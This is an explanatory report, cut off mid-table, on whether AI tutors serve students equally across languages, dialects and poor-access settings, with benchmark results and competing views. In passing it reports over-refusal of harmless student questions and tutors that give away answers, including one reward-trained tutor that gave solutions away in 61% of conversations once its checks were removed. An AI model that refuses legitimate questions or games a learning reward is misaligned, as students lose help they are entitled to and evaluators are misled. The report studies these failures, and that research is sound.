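# Whether AI tutors behave equally well across languages, dialects and low-resource settings

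## What an AI tutor is and what equal behaviour would mean

An AI tutor is a language model set up to help a student learn through hints, questions, explanations and feedback. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Teaching by computer is much older. The earlier programs, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems, mostly use questions and replies written in advance, and they work poorly when a student asks something their developers did not foresee. A language model can compose a reply to whatever the student writes. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, lists this flexibility first among the gains over the older systems, and names accuracy, judgement about teaching and students' possible dependence on the tool as new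 concerns.

The same flexibility makes equal treatment harder to check. A scripted program shows every student the same hint for the same mistake, but a language model writes a new reply each time, and that reply can change with the language of the question, the student's grammar, or anything the student mentioned earlier. AI tutors are now available to students who write in Telugu, Kiswahili or African American English, and to students who share one tablet on a weak connection. How developers make the models partly determines whether these students get the same accuracy, teaching, safety and respect as a fluent English speaker with a good connection.

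### How a language model becomes a tutor

Development starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and splits it into fragments of words called tokens. Companies also bill for use by the token. The developer then adjusts the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. The model acquires most of its vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge at this stage.

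English makes up about 43% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and an even larger share of the text that models are trained on. Few companies publish the mix of languages in their training text, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt, identified the language of each passage, and used the resulting mix as an estimate of the mix in the training text. By this estimate, English made up 92.3% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, whose developer published the mix, the estimated order of languages matched the real one fairly well. Telugu has some 96 million speakers but makes up only 0.02% of Common Crawl, according to Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and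 colleagues (2025) in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*.

How much this imbalance matters probably depends on the school subject. When Takase and Honda compared models on tests in Japanese, scores in mathematics and general knowledge correlated with the total amount of training, whatever its language, while scores on Japanese culture correlated with the amount of training on Japanese. A tutor trained mostly on English may therefore teach fractions fairly well in Telugu but local history badly, although Japanese has far more digital text than Telugu, so the pattern could differ there.

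A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations and human preferences. To collect preferences, they have people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Training then makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a rare breakdown of this material. General English made up 81.99% of the preference comparisons and a multilingual category made up 5.19%. Among the example conversations, the shares were 52.66% and 3.01%, and much of the rest was code and reasoning. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project that writes such data for ten Indian languages, describes the large datasets of this kind as predominantly English too.

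Safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is part of the same stage and also favours English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving safety, found a clear lack of non-English datasets. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) note in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that 113 of the 144 are in English only. In their own experiments, which started from models without working safeguards, safety training only in English did not ensure safe replies in other European languages.

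At this point the model is a general assistant, and Google's LearnLM Team (2024) observed in *LearnLM* that such systems present information by default, whereas a human tutor would engage the student. The quickest remedy is a system instruction, which is text that a developer places before the conversation and that takes precedence over what the student types. A developer can use one to tell the model not to give away the answer, for example. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutor in ChatGPT that works this way, using instructions the company wrote with teachers. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its models later.

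Google's LearnLM Team used a longer process. It began each example conversation with an instruction describing the teaching in it, asked raters to judge replies by how well they followed such instructions, and mixed this material into Gemini's ordinary training so that the model would keep its other skills. English can dominate this kind of training too. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), which documents an earlier Google tutor trained on teaching dialogues, lists "text-only and English-only" among its limitations.

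Many students ask a general chatbot for help with homework instead of using a purpose-made tutor. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) treats this as a separate case because the help a student gets from an unmodified model is the baseline for judging any purpose-made tutor.

### Four kinds of behaviour, and learning

Suppose two students, one writing in English and one in Telugu, both add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5. The tutor can treat them differently in several ways.

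A tutor may be more accurate in one language than in another. Accuracy means that what the tutor says is true, including its assessment of the student's work. A tutor that catches a mistake in English but praises the same wrong answer in Telugu is less accurate in Telugu, even if its own arithmetic is always correct.

The tutor may also give both students accurate replies but teach only one of them. For example, it might ask the English-speaking student to compare 2/5 with 1/2 and notice that the total is smaller than one of its parts, but tell the Telugu-speaking student that the answer is 5/6. Giving a student the answer instead of helping them reach it is known as telling. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from a 2007 term for the underlying problem, which is that too little help leaves the student stuck, while too much means the tutor does the work.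 The paper attributes models' tendency to tell to training text full of questions followed by answers, and to preference training that rewards immediately helpful replies.

Gupta and colleagues turned the distinction into a score. One language model tutors another, which plays a student holding to a wrong solution. A conversation is a success if the student model states the right answer, and an adjusted success if it does so without the tutor revealing it first. The tutoring score is the harmonic mean of the success rate *S* and the adjusted success rate *A*, or 2*SA*/(*S* + *A*). This penalises giving answers away more than a plain average would. A tutor with 90% success but only 30% adjusted success scores 45%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

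An AI tutor can fail on safety by giving a harmful reply, such as encouraging self-harm when a student writes about it, or by refusing a harmless request, such as a history student's question about why armies used poison gas in 1915. The second failure is called over-refusal, and in a looser sense it includes hedged replies that leave out what the student needed. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) shows that the same language can have both weaker protection and less helpful replies to harmless questions, so weak safeguards do not necessarily spare students from over-refusal.

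A tutor's manner is how it treats a student, apart from the content it teaches. It includes respect, warmth, the amount of criticism and the form of address. Gupta and colleagues read the weak Czech tutoring conversations and found that the language switched between levels of formality so much that it was distracting. English speakers would rarely have this problem because English has one word for "you".

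A tutor can behave equally in these four respects without giving identical replies. After interviews across the education sector, the LearnLM Team concluded that behaviour that suits one setting may contradict what suits another. It is appropriate, for example, for a tutor to use shorter sentences with a beginner. A fair comparison therefore holds the student's needs fixed (the same mistake, level and request) and varies only the language, the dialect or the student's identity.

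How a tutor behaves and how much a student learns need to be measured separately. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student (a smaller language model) did better on a fresh version of the problem without seeing the tutor's words. When they removed the checks on wrong statements and on giving away the solution, the tutor gave it away in 61% of conversations. The simulated student gained just as much, so the learning score alone would not have revealed the change in the tutor's behaviour. Real students' learning also depends on their circumstances. Two students may learn different amounts from a tutor that behaves identically towards them if one has an hour a day in a quiet room and the other has ten minutes on a tablet shared with four classmates. A student whose school has no mathematics teacher could also gain more from an error-prone tutor than a well-taught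 student gains from a good one.

### Languages, dialects and settings

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train models on, however many people speak it. Telugu qualifies by its small share of the web. Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers in one of the richest countries in the world, also qualifies. *LuxIT* (2025), which supplies training conversations in Luxembourgish, uses "low-resource" to mean that data and tools are scarce.

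A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, and a tutor that treats it as a mistake for "she is working" has misunderstood the sentence. A model can therefore be strong in a language but weak in some of its dialects. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", in data that developers use to train models. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and in all 21 later-stage datasets, where they made up 76% of the matches. Dialects that people seldom write down are likely to be much scarcer in such data than British English, which has its own dictionaries, newspapers and school systems, though the audit did not count them.

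A student who learned English after another language may make errors that, unlike dialect features, follow no community's rules and that change as the student improves. The student may want these errors corrected, whereas correcting a dialect speaker's grammar during a mathematics lesson is at best a distraction.

A low-resource setting is a school or home short of connectivity, devices, power, money or trained teachers, which is a different problem from a shortage of training data in a language. A village school that teaches in English might have six tablets for forty students and lose power twice a week. The tutor answers those students in its best language, but they can't always reach it. A student in Hyderabad may have a new phone and a fast connection but write to the tutor in Telugu. That student needs better training data in Telugu, which would do nothing for the village school, and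 would gain little from a cheaper connection. Many students face both shortages at once, which is one reason people confuse them.

### The size of a gap

A performance gap is the difference in score between two groups of users, or two languages, on the same task. The score may come from an answer key, human raters or a model judge, which is another language model that grades the replies. When the score is an accuracy, two common measures of the gap are the absolute gap, *a* − *b*, in percentage points, and the ratio of error rates, (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy in English and *b* is the accuracy in the other language.

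A hypothetical tutor might be right 96% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Kiswahili. The gap in accuracy is only 6 percentage points, but the error rate is 2.5 times as high in Kiswahili (10% compared with 4%). If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a lesson of ten replies is about 34% in English and 65% in Kiswahili.

The two measures can also rank real models in opposite orders. Takase and Honda report the accuracy of several open models, now more than a year old, on grade-school mathematics problems. Two of these models appear below beside the invented case.

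| Case | English | Other language | Absolute gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tutor, Kiswahili | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), Telugu | 96.0% | 82.8% | 13.2 points | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), Telugu | 78.8% | 53.2% | 25.6 points | 2.2 |

Llama is the more unequal of the two real models if we measure the absolute gap, but Gemma is more unequal if we use the ratio. A student who writes in Telugu would still do better with Gemma, which gets 17% of the problems wrong compared with Llama's 47%, so the level of the score matters as well as the gap. The ratio also becomes unstable when errors are rare. On a test of 100 questions, two more mistakes in English would cut the invented tutor's ratio from 2.5 to 1.7.

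### Reading the result of a trial

The scores an AI tutor gets on tests describe how it behaves. To find out what students learn from it, researchers run a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign students, classes or schools to a programme or a comparison group and later compare results. Random assignment matters because students who choose to use a tutor may be keener or richer than those who do not, and might have scored higher anyway. With enough students or schools, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the programme.

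Suppose a lottery gives 1,000 of a district's 2,000 students an AI tutor for a year. At the end, they average 54 points on a test and the other 1,000 average 50. Whether four points is a large difference depends on how widely scores vary, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it. The same four points would be 0.4 SD on a test with an SD of 10, so comparing effects across different tests and countries requires caution.

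Suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 students ever opened the tutor, and that those 500 gained 8 points each while the rest gained nothing. The average gain across all 1,000 is still 4 points. This average effect on everyone assigned to the tutor, whether or not they used it, is called the intent-to-treat effect. The effect on users is twice as large, 0.4 SD. A family deciding whether to use the tutor might care more about the larger figure, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for it needs the smaller one, which accounts for students kept from using the tutor by dead batteries, absence or missing passwords.

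A trial of this kind compares students who have the tutor with similar students who do not, and cannot by itself show that the tutor serves two groups equally well. If the tutor raised scores by 0.3 SD among students working in English and by 0.2 SD among students working in Kiswahili, both groups would benefit, but the gap between them would grow by 0.1 SD.

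## Three views of whether learners are served equally

Researchers, companies and funders who work on AI tutors disagree about whether the tutors serve students equally well, and most hold something close to one of three views. The access view is that the best models already work nearly as well in other languages as in English, and that a slightly weaker tutor is far better than none. The shortfall view is that models regularly do worse for certain groups of students, who are also the least able to notice the problem. The delivery view is that a model's behaviour matters less than whether a school has supportive teachers, time in the timetable, working devices and students who use the tutor. These names are shorthand, and several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

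### The access view

The main evidence on languages comes from two versions of one study by Gupta and colleagues. Their April 2025 preprint compared English with six other languages. They called the frequent drop in performance from English "significant", but found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did consistently well, with a few exceptions. The version published that July, *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?*, added Mandarin and German and concluded that at least some models "more or less maintain their levels of performance across all languages".

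The true gap may be smaller than the one Gupta and colleagues measured. They translated most of the test material by machine and found some of the translations harder to follow than the English, so part of the gap could come from the translation. On most tasks, the models did better with instructions in English than in the student's language. They took this as a sign that developers could easily carry English applications over to other languages.

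It is harder to show from this study that the gap is closing, because it tested each model only once. Developers have since replaced those models, and the newer ones are probably better in most languages, but they may still perform worse in those languages than in English. Gupta and colleagues also found that some models did terribly on particular tasks and languages, and they advise schools to check a model in the language and task they need before using it.

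The other half of the access view concerns students who have nobody else to ask. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) argues that a lack of individual attention has long been the limit on learning. Some families can pay for a private tutor, while others need their children to work or look after younger siblings. The report cites a 2022 international test in which 47% of disadvantaged students in OECD countries fell below basic proficiency in mathematics, compared with 14% of advantaged students. For a student with no one to help, an imperfect explanation may be the only one available.

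Companies have acted on this reasoning, though they also have a commercial interest in wide use. Google is offering higher-education students in 27 African countries a free year of its AI Plus plan (Patel, 2026, *Google opens AI Plus to African students free for a year*). It is also working with partners to bring its open Gemma models to educators in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa (Kinoti, 2026, *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa*). An Estonian partner of OpenAI describes the aim of its national programme as "equal access" for every teacher and high school student. Equality in this sense means that everyone has the tool, however well it works for each of them.

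OpenAI calls the evidence on learning "early and mixed". It cites a trial in Turkey in which students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. A tutor with teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. A badly designed tutor can therefore be worse than none. A single product could cause the same harm in only some languages if, for example, it guided students in English but mostly gave away answers in Telugu.

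### The shortfall view

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) began from the same hope that AI could make access to information fairer. They placed short user biographies before test questions and found that three models answered at least some of the questions less accurately when the biography suggested little schooling or weak English. They concluded that this makes the models "unreliable sources of information towards their most vulnerable users".

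They also argue that people tend to rely on AI too much, and that a student with little schooling or no teacher has few ways to check a reply. The students who depend most on a tutor could therefore get the most errors and be least able to catch them. Poole-Dayan told MIT News that such people "could receive subpar, false, or even harmful information". Kabbara pointed out that the effects compound, since the largest drop in accuracy was for users with both less education and weaker English. Memory features, which carry details about a user from one conversation to the next, could spread the problem to students who never write a biography.

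As the access view assumes, an imperfect tutor is more valuable to students who have no other help, but its mistakes are also harder for them to catch. A student who has no good teacher to ask about a strange explanation may learn it for the exam.

Others see a similar pattern across languages. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested several models on 54 factual questions with education in mind and found poorer answers in languages other than English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) attributes the problem to the scarcity of web content in the languages of low- and middle-income countries, and warns that this limits how accurately AI can serve billions of people.

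Safety research is also skewed toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from major language-technology conferences and workshops and found that most of the safety work dealt only with English. It also examined 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Korir, writing from an AI research lab in Nairobi, says in a commentary of the same title that the survey described a disconnect he had already encountered in his own work.

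Yong and colleagues describe the language gap in research as growing, which is true of the number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that covered another language was higher in 2024, at 23%, than in 2020, when it was one in seven and there were hardly any papers. Paper counts measure researchers' attention, and a model could in principle behave safely in a language that few researchers have studied.

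Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the datasets themselves and found that claims of coverage for a dozen or more languages often fail when one examines a single language. For example, the Hausa material in one dataset fell below the translation standard set by the dataset's own creators, while Swahili material from the same process passed easily. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that such gaps are "measurable and addressable, not inherent". People who hold the shortfall view can therefore accept that the gap will close if developers work on it, while doubting that it will close by itself.

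### The delivery view

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, bases its view on the record of earlier technology. Its *AI for social good* reports that Peru invested about $180 million in laptops for students, who were marginally worse off ten years later. Its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) says that success depends "not only on model performance" but also on delivery, institutions, trust and safeguards, and warns that missing devices, poor connections and limited digital skills will restrict who benefits. On this account, a tutor that treats all students the same can still serve them unequally. Olsen and Thomas (2026), in *Will AI in education succeed?*, similarly describe education technology as a tool that needs a support system.

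The most detailed evidence comes from a school district in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the teaching platform Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools there. Students had free access to it during compulsory remedial lessons with a teacher present. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Scores rose by about as much as expected from Khan Academy practice without AI. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main limit was how seldom students used the tutor, rather than its abilities. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, told the education news site Chalkbeat that the study highlighted "how much motivation matters".

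Oreopoulos and Low note that struggling students are the least likely to seek help unprompted, so a tutor that waits for questions will do less for them even if it answers everyone equally well. Changing the tutor's behaviour may partly remedy this. They suggest that students might use a tutor more if it spoke or watched how they were working, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. The trial took place in schools with enough devices for daily sessions. It shows that access is not sufficient there, but it doesn't show how much a better model would help where access is poor.

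In the Yidan Prize's *AI for Foundational Learning in Africa* (2026), a working group wants developers to ask what teachers and children need before asking what AI can do. Teachers in Senegal told the group that they feel confident using a tool once the ministry has validated its content. The group would judge tools only by learning, not by use or downloads. It says "not yet" to countries that cannot afford to build and test a tool well, since it rejects the idea that any tutor is better than none.

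The same group calls investment in African languages a prerequisite, which brings it close to the shortfall view. One of its examples is a chatbot that helps a teacher pronounce sounds in Wolof. It supports the teacher, as the delivery view recommends, but it is useless if the model's Wolof is poor. J-PAL also lists narrow training data among the risks to equity.

### Where the views answer different questions

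People disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. Those who hold the access view compare a student who has a tutor with the same student without one, while those who stress the shortfall compare two students who use the same tutor. The delivery view mostly concerns what a whole programme achieves, including for students who rarely open the software.

The hypothetical tutor from the previous section, which makes more errors in Kiswahili, could fit all three views. It may serve Kiswahili speakers worse than English speakers and still be a great help to a Kiswahili speaker who has nobody else to ask. Its accuracy in either language matters little to a student whose school has had no power all week.

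In a simple model of how the concerns interact, a student's learning gain is the hours of use multiplied by the gain per hour. Suppose an hour with the tutor in English produces a gain of 0.01 SD. This figure is invented, and real gains would be less regular.

| Student | Hours of use | Gain per hour | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, good access | 20 | 0.010 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Kiswahili, good access | 20 | 0.008 SD | 0.16 SD |
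| English, poor access | 5 | 0.010 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Kiswahili, poor access | 5 | 0.008 SD | 0.04 SD |

Poor access reduces learning far more than the weaker language does here, which fits the delivery view, but every student still gains something, as the access view holds. Both conclusions depend on the gain per hour staying positive. If a tutor mostly gives away answers in Kiswahili, an hour of use could do harm, and better delivery would then increase that harm. The two factors may also affect each other, since a student who gets confusing or condescending replies will probably use the tutor less.

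### Findings that would count against each view

Some disagreements remain even when everyone makes the same comparison. They concern six matters of fact.

A large drop in quality from English to other languages would count against the access view if it appeared in the best current models on questions written by native speakers, because neither old technology nor poor translation could then explain it. Near-equal accuracy and teaching quality in many low-resource languages would count against the shortfall view. Researchers could test the delivery view by giving some schools a stronger model and similar schools a weaker one, while keeping teachers, devices and lesson time the same. A large difference in learning would mean that the model matters more than the delivery view implies.

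The access view's evidence compares whole languages, so dialect needs to be tested separately. A student who writes "she be working" is writing in English, the language in which models are strongest. If a tutor misjudged that student's mathematics more often than that of students who write standard English, or kept correcting the grammar, the access view would be wrong about a group that scores for English as a whole do not capture. The shortfall view would be weaker if tutors gave the same diagnosis, hints and tone in both dialects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that one model sometimes mimicked broken English in its replies to less educated users, but they did not separate the effect of dialect from the effects of schooling and background.

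Views also differ on how a student's identity affects a tutor's answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom give a chatbot their biography, that their generated biographies may have exaggerated stereotypes, and that they tested only English. If current models gave equally accurate answers when such details came up naturally in conversation, this part of the shortfall view would be out of date. If accuracy still dropped for some students, a good average score in a language would no longer mean that every student who uses it gets good answers, which would weaken the access view.

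Weak safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim that a slightly weaker tutor is better than none, because one reply that encourages self-harm can outweigh many good lessons. Average scores can hide such failures. Yong and colleagues point to Vicuna, an early open model that averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. Self-harm deserves particular attention because Onuoha and colleagues found no native-language material on it in either group of African-language data they studied. Similar weakness in current models would count against the access view, while equal protection in every language and for every type of harm would count against the shortfall view. The delivery view would be less convincing if harmful replies regularly reached students in well-supervised classes.

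People also disagree about how a poor connection affects the service. It may only reduce the hours of use, in which case better delivery would solve the problem. It may also lead a school to use a smaller model that runs on its own devices, which could be less accurate, particularly in local languages. If students with weak connections routinely got a much worse tutor, the scores of the best models would be poor evidence for the access view. The delivery view would also need revision, because poor connections would affect the tutor's behaviour as well as its reach. If the smaller models taught nearly as well, the access view would be stronger.

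Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reported for Google DeepMind that most students in a Sierra Leone trial benefited, but that those with stronger mathematics skills benefited most. This supports the modest claim that a tutor is better than none, but counts against the more ambitious claim that wide access narrows gaps. A trial in which disadvantaged students used the tutor and gained nothing would undermine the modest claim too. If they gained as much as other students or more, that would count against the shortfall view, and large gains from a tutor without teacher support would count against the delivery view. Few studies have examined who gains, and Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative, describes AI's effect on educational equity as "largely unexamined" in causal research.

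## Tutoring quality in languages other than English

How much worse an AI tutor performs in a language other than English depends heavily on the task being tested. In 2025, models could identify a student's misconception almost as well in Telugu as in English, but several did far worse at holding a whole tutoring conversation in Telugu. Tests of mathematics, school facts and language teaching also show gaps, mostly in models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

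### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

Gupta and colleagues tested six models current in early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Cohere's Command A. The tests covered English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech, with 1,000 examples per task and 200 for the tutoring conversations.

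In the first task, the model had to choose which of four misconceptions explained a student's wrong answer to a multiple-choice mathematics question. For instance, a student who gives 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 has confused factors with multiples. In the second task, the model had to choose which of four pieces of feedback fitted the student's answer. If a film starts at 8.50pm and lasts 2 hours and 52 minutes, a student who says it ends at 11.02pm needs a reminder that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100. Random guessing would score 25% on either task.

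The third task was a tutoring conversation with a simulated student. In the fourth, the model marked a translated sentence out of five, then marked the same translation with one word replaced by a random one. It passed if it gave the altered version a lower mark. Random marking would pass about 40% of the time. All the translations were from English, so English has no score on this task.

The table shows GPT-4o's results with instructions in English. The last column is the average for all six models over the first three tasks, and it includes runs with translated instructions.

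| Language | Finding the misconception | Choosing feedback | Tutoring | Grading translations | Six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6% | 53.4% | 94.7% | – | 70.9% |
| Ukrainian | 95.7% | 50.3% | 91.2% | 98.0% | 67.8% |
| Arabic | 95.9% | 49.6% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 67.4% |
| Farsi | 94.8% | 50.2% | 85.6% | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| Hindi | 94.5% | 48.7% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Czech | 96.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 98.7% | 55.3% |
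| Telugu | 95.2% | 45.2% | 50.1% | 77.2% | 49.7% |

GPT-4o lost at most about three points on the misconceptions task in any language. The weakest result on that task with English instructions was still 85.5%, from Command A in Telugu.

Choosing feedback was hard in every language. The models often picked the feedback written for students who had answered correctly, on the grounds that it would give the student the most information. Claude did this in 75% of the English examples and 81.5% of the Telugu ones. Some labels may also be wrong. In one printed example, six pencils cost £1.50 and the student prices three at 25p. The feedback labelled as correct is about halving £1.50 incorrectly, but 25p is the price of one pencil, and that explanation is among the other options.

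GPT-4o graded Telugu translations fairly well, but Llama scored 33.7% and Command A 25.2%, both worse than random marking, so a student learning to translate into Telugu could not have relied on either.

### The tutoring score, worked through

GPT-4o's results in Telugu show what lies behind a low tutoring score. Its student reached the answer in 77.5% of conversations, and the tutor gave it away in 40.5%. That leaves 77.5 − 40.5 = 37.0% in which the student got there without being told. The harmonic mean of the two success rates is then:

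2 × 77.5 × 37.0 / (77.5 + 37.0) = 50.1%

In English, the student succeeded in 96.0% of conversations and the tutor told the student the answer in 2.5%, for a score of 94.7%. According to the caption to these results, the telling rates are reversed so that higher is better, but the published scores are consistent only with plain rates, so this report treats them as plain rates.

| Tutor | English: success | English: telling | English: score | Telugu: success | Telugu: telling | Telugu: score |
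|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.5% | 1.0% | 93.0% | 61.0% | 4.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 2.5% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Command A | 96.0% | 1.0% | 95.5% | 63.5% | 33.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.5% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 77.5% | 51.0% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.5% | 84.0% | 22.1% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 27.7% |
| Mistral Large | 82.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 2.9% |

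Mistral Large never gave away the answer in English, but in Telugu it did so in nearly every conversation where the student reached the right answer. A school that tested it only in English would have missed this. Llama and GPT-4o helped equal numbers of Telugu students reach the right answer, but Llama gave the answer away to more of them. Gemini followed its instructions much better than either, so it has the highest Telugu score even though fewer of its students succeeded.

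Claude tutored about as poorly in English as in other languages. It gave the answer away in most conversations in every language, and its score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English.

Translation errors cannot explain the fall in tutoring scores, because Gupta and colleagues left the mathematics problems for this task in English and held only the conversation in the other language. The simulated student is a more likely cause. It was a weaker model, and its poor Telugu may have kept it from understanding good help. But all six tutors taught the same kind of student, and their telling rates in Telugu ranged from 4% to 69%, so much of the difference must come from the tutors.

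### When hints in English work better

Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, looked at which language a hint should be in. They gave 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages to two small models playing students: Mistral 7B, which is strongest in English, and the multilingual Aya 8B. When a student got a problem wrong, a tutor model received the problem, the wrong solution and the correct answer, and wrote a hint phrased as a question. The student then tried again.

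The tutor was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It could receive instructions and write hints in either English or the language of the problem. For the fourth kind of hint, Google Translate translated an English hint into the student's language. Combining two students, two tutors, two languages of instruction for the student and four kinds of hint across 11 languages gave 352 experiments.

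Tonga and colleagues measured the gain as the increase in problems solved after a hint, divided by the number solved before it. In four languages they class as low-resource (Bengali, Thai, Telugu and Swahili), the larger tutor's English hints produced an average gain of 40.5% when the students' instructions were also in English. Hints written in the student's language by a tutor instructed in that language produced a gain of 12.3%.

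These percentages make the effect look larger than it was. Mistral 7B solved only one of the 250 Telugu problems unaided and two after English hints, which counts as a gain of 100%. Across these languages, the two students had solved 247 of 2,000 problems before any hints.

| Kind of hint | Further problems solved |
|---|---|
| Written in English | 51 |
| Written in English, then machine-translated | 30 |
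| Written in the student's language, tutor instructed in English | 35 |
| Written in the student's language, tutor instructed in that language | 30 |

English hints still did best, but most of the problems remained unsolved whatever the language. The hints in the second row had the same content as those in the first but helped less once translated. At least part of the advantage of English therefore came from what the student could read, or from what the translation lost, rather than from the quality of the tutor's ideas.

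English hints did not have an advantage in every setting. In the seven languages with more training text, including English, average gains differed by only about one percentage point between kinds of hint, and English hints had the smallest gain when the students' instructions were in English. When Mistral 7B received its instructions in the low-resource language, hints in that language produced a larger average gain than English ones (14.9% compared with 12.1%). Results with the smaller tutor showed no consistent pattern.

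The smaller tutor also leaked more answers. When it wrote hints for Aya in low-resource languages, following instructions in those languages, the correct number appeared in about 8% of cases, compared with under 1% in the better-resourced languages. The check only searched for the number, so it will have counted some mentions that didn't give the answer away, but the difference is in the same direction as the rise in telling that Gupta and colleagues found.

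### Instructions in English, replies in the student's language

A tutoring system can use English in the developer's hidden instructions, in the working that the model writes before it replies, and in the reply itself. The student only has to read the reply. Much of the disagreement about whether to use English goes away when these three uses are considered separately.

English instructions often help because models learn to follow instructions mostly from English examples. An instruction translated word for word may also use phrasing that is unusual in the model's training data, even if speakers of the language can understand it. And a model instructed in English tends to write its working in English, the language in which it usually reasons best.

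Gupta and colleagues found that models did modestly better on average with English instructions (71.6% against 66.2%, excluding the tutoring task), but some did much worse without them. When the instructions were in Telugu, Mistral Large's accuracy on misconceptions fell from 89.7% to 35.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. GPT-4o's score for choosing Telugu feedback did fall, from 45.2% to 13.9%, mostly because it chose the feedback for the correct answer far more often. Gemini, however, improved from 51.9% to 82.1% at grading Telugu translations when its instructions were also in Telugu.

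Stronger models may already benefit less from English instructions. When Tonga and colleagues chose their tutors, they had Llama 3.3 70B solve the problems itself. It solved 84.8% of the Telugu problems with Telugu instructions and 81.6% with English instructions, and the difference was similar in Swahili. In French, it did better with English instructions. Developers would therefore do better to test instructions in both languages than to assume that English is safer.

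Hidden English instructions don't directly harm the student if the reply is in good Telugu. Llama 3.3 70B wrote more than 99% of its hints in the requested language even when instructed in English. The instructions can still cause problems for the adults around the student. Gupta and colleagues recommend English partly because it lets English-speaking developers check the model's working, but a teacher in a Telugu-medium school may be unable to read either the instructions or the working, and so has less chance of finding out why the tutor keeps making the same mistake.

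English hints suited the simulated students because those students were language models trained largely on English. Even an excellent hint in English may be useless to a ten-year-old who has only ever studied in Telugu. Students who study mathematics in English but speak another language at home might want the technical terms in English and the explanation in their home language. The simulations did not cover such students.

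### Mathematics and school facts

A tutor also has to know the subject. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on three sets of mathematics problems in English, German, French and Luxembourgish. They compared three methods, which were asking for the answer alone, for step-by-step working, and for a short computer program that outputs the answer. They also tried each method with five attempts, choosing the most common answer.

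| Problems and method | English | German | French | Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school (GSM8K), one answer only | 78.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| Grade-school (GSM8K), working, five attempts | 87.5% | 71.2% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP), one answer only | 81.6% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 44.2% |
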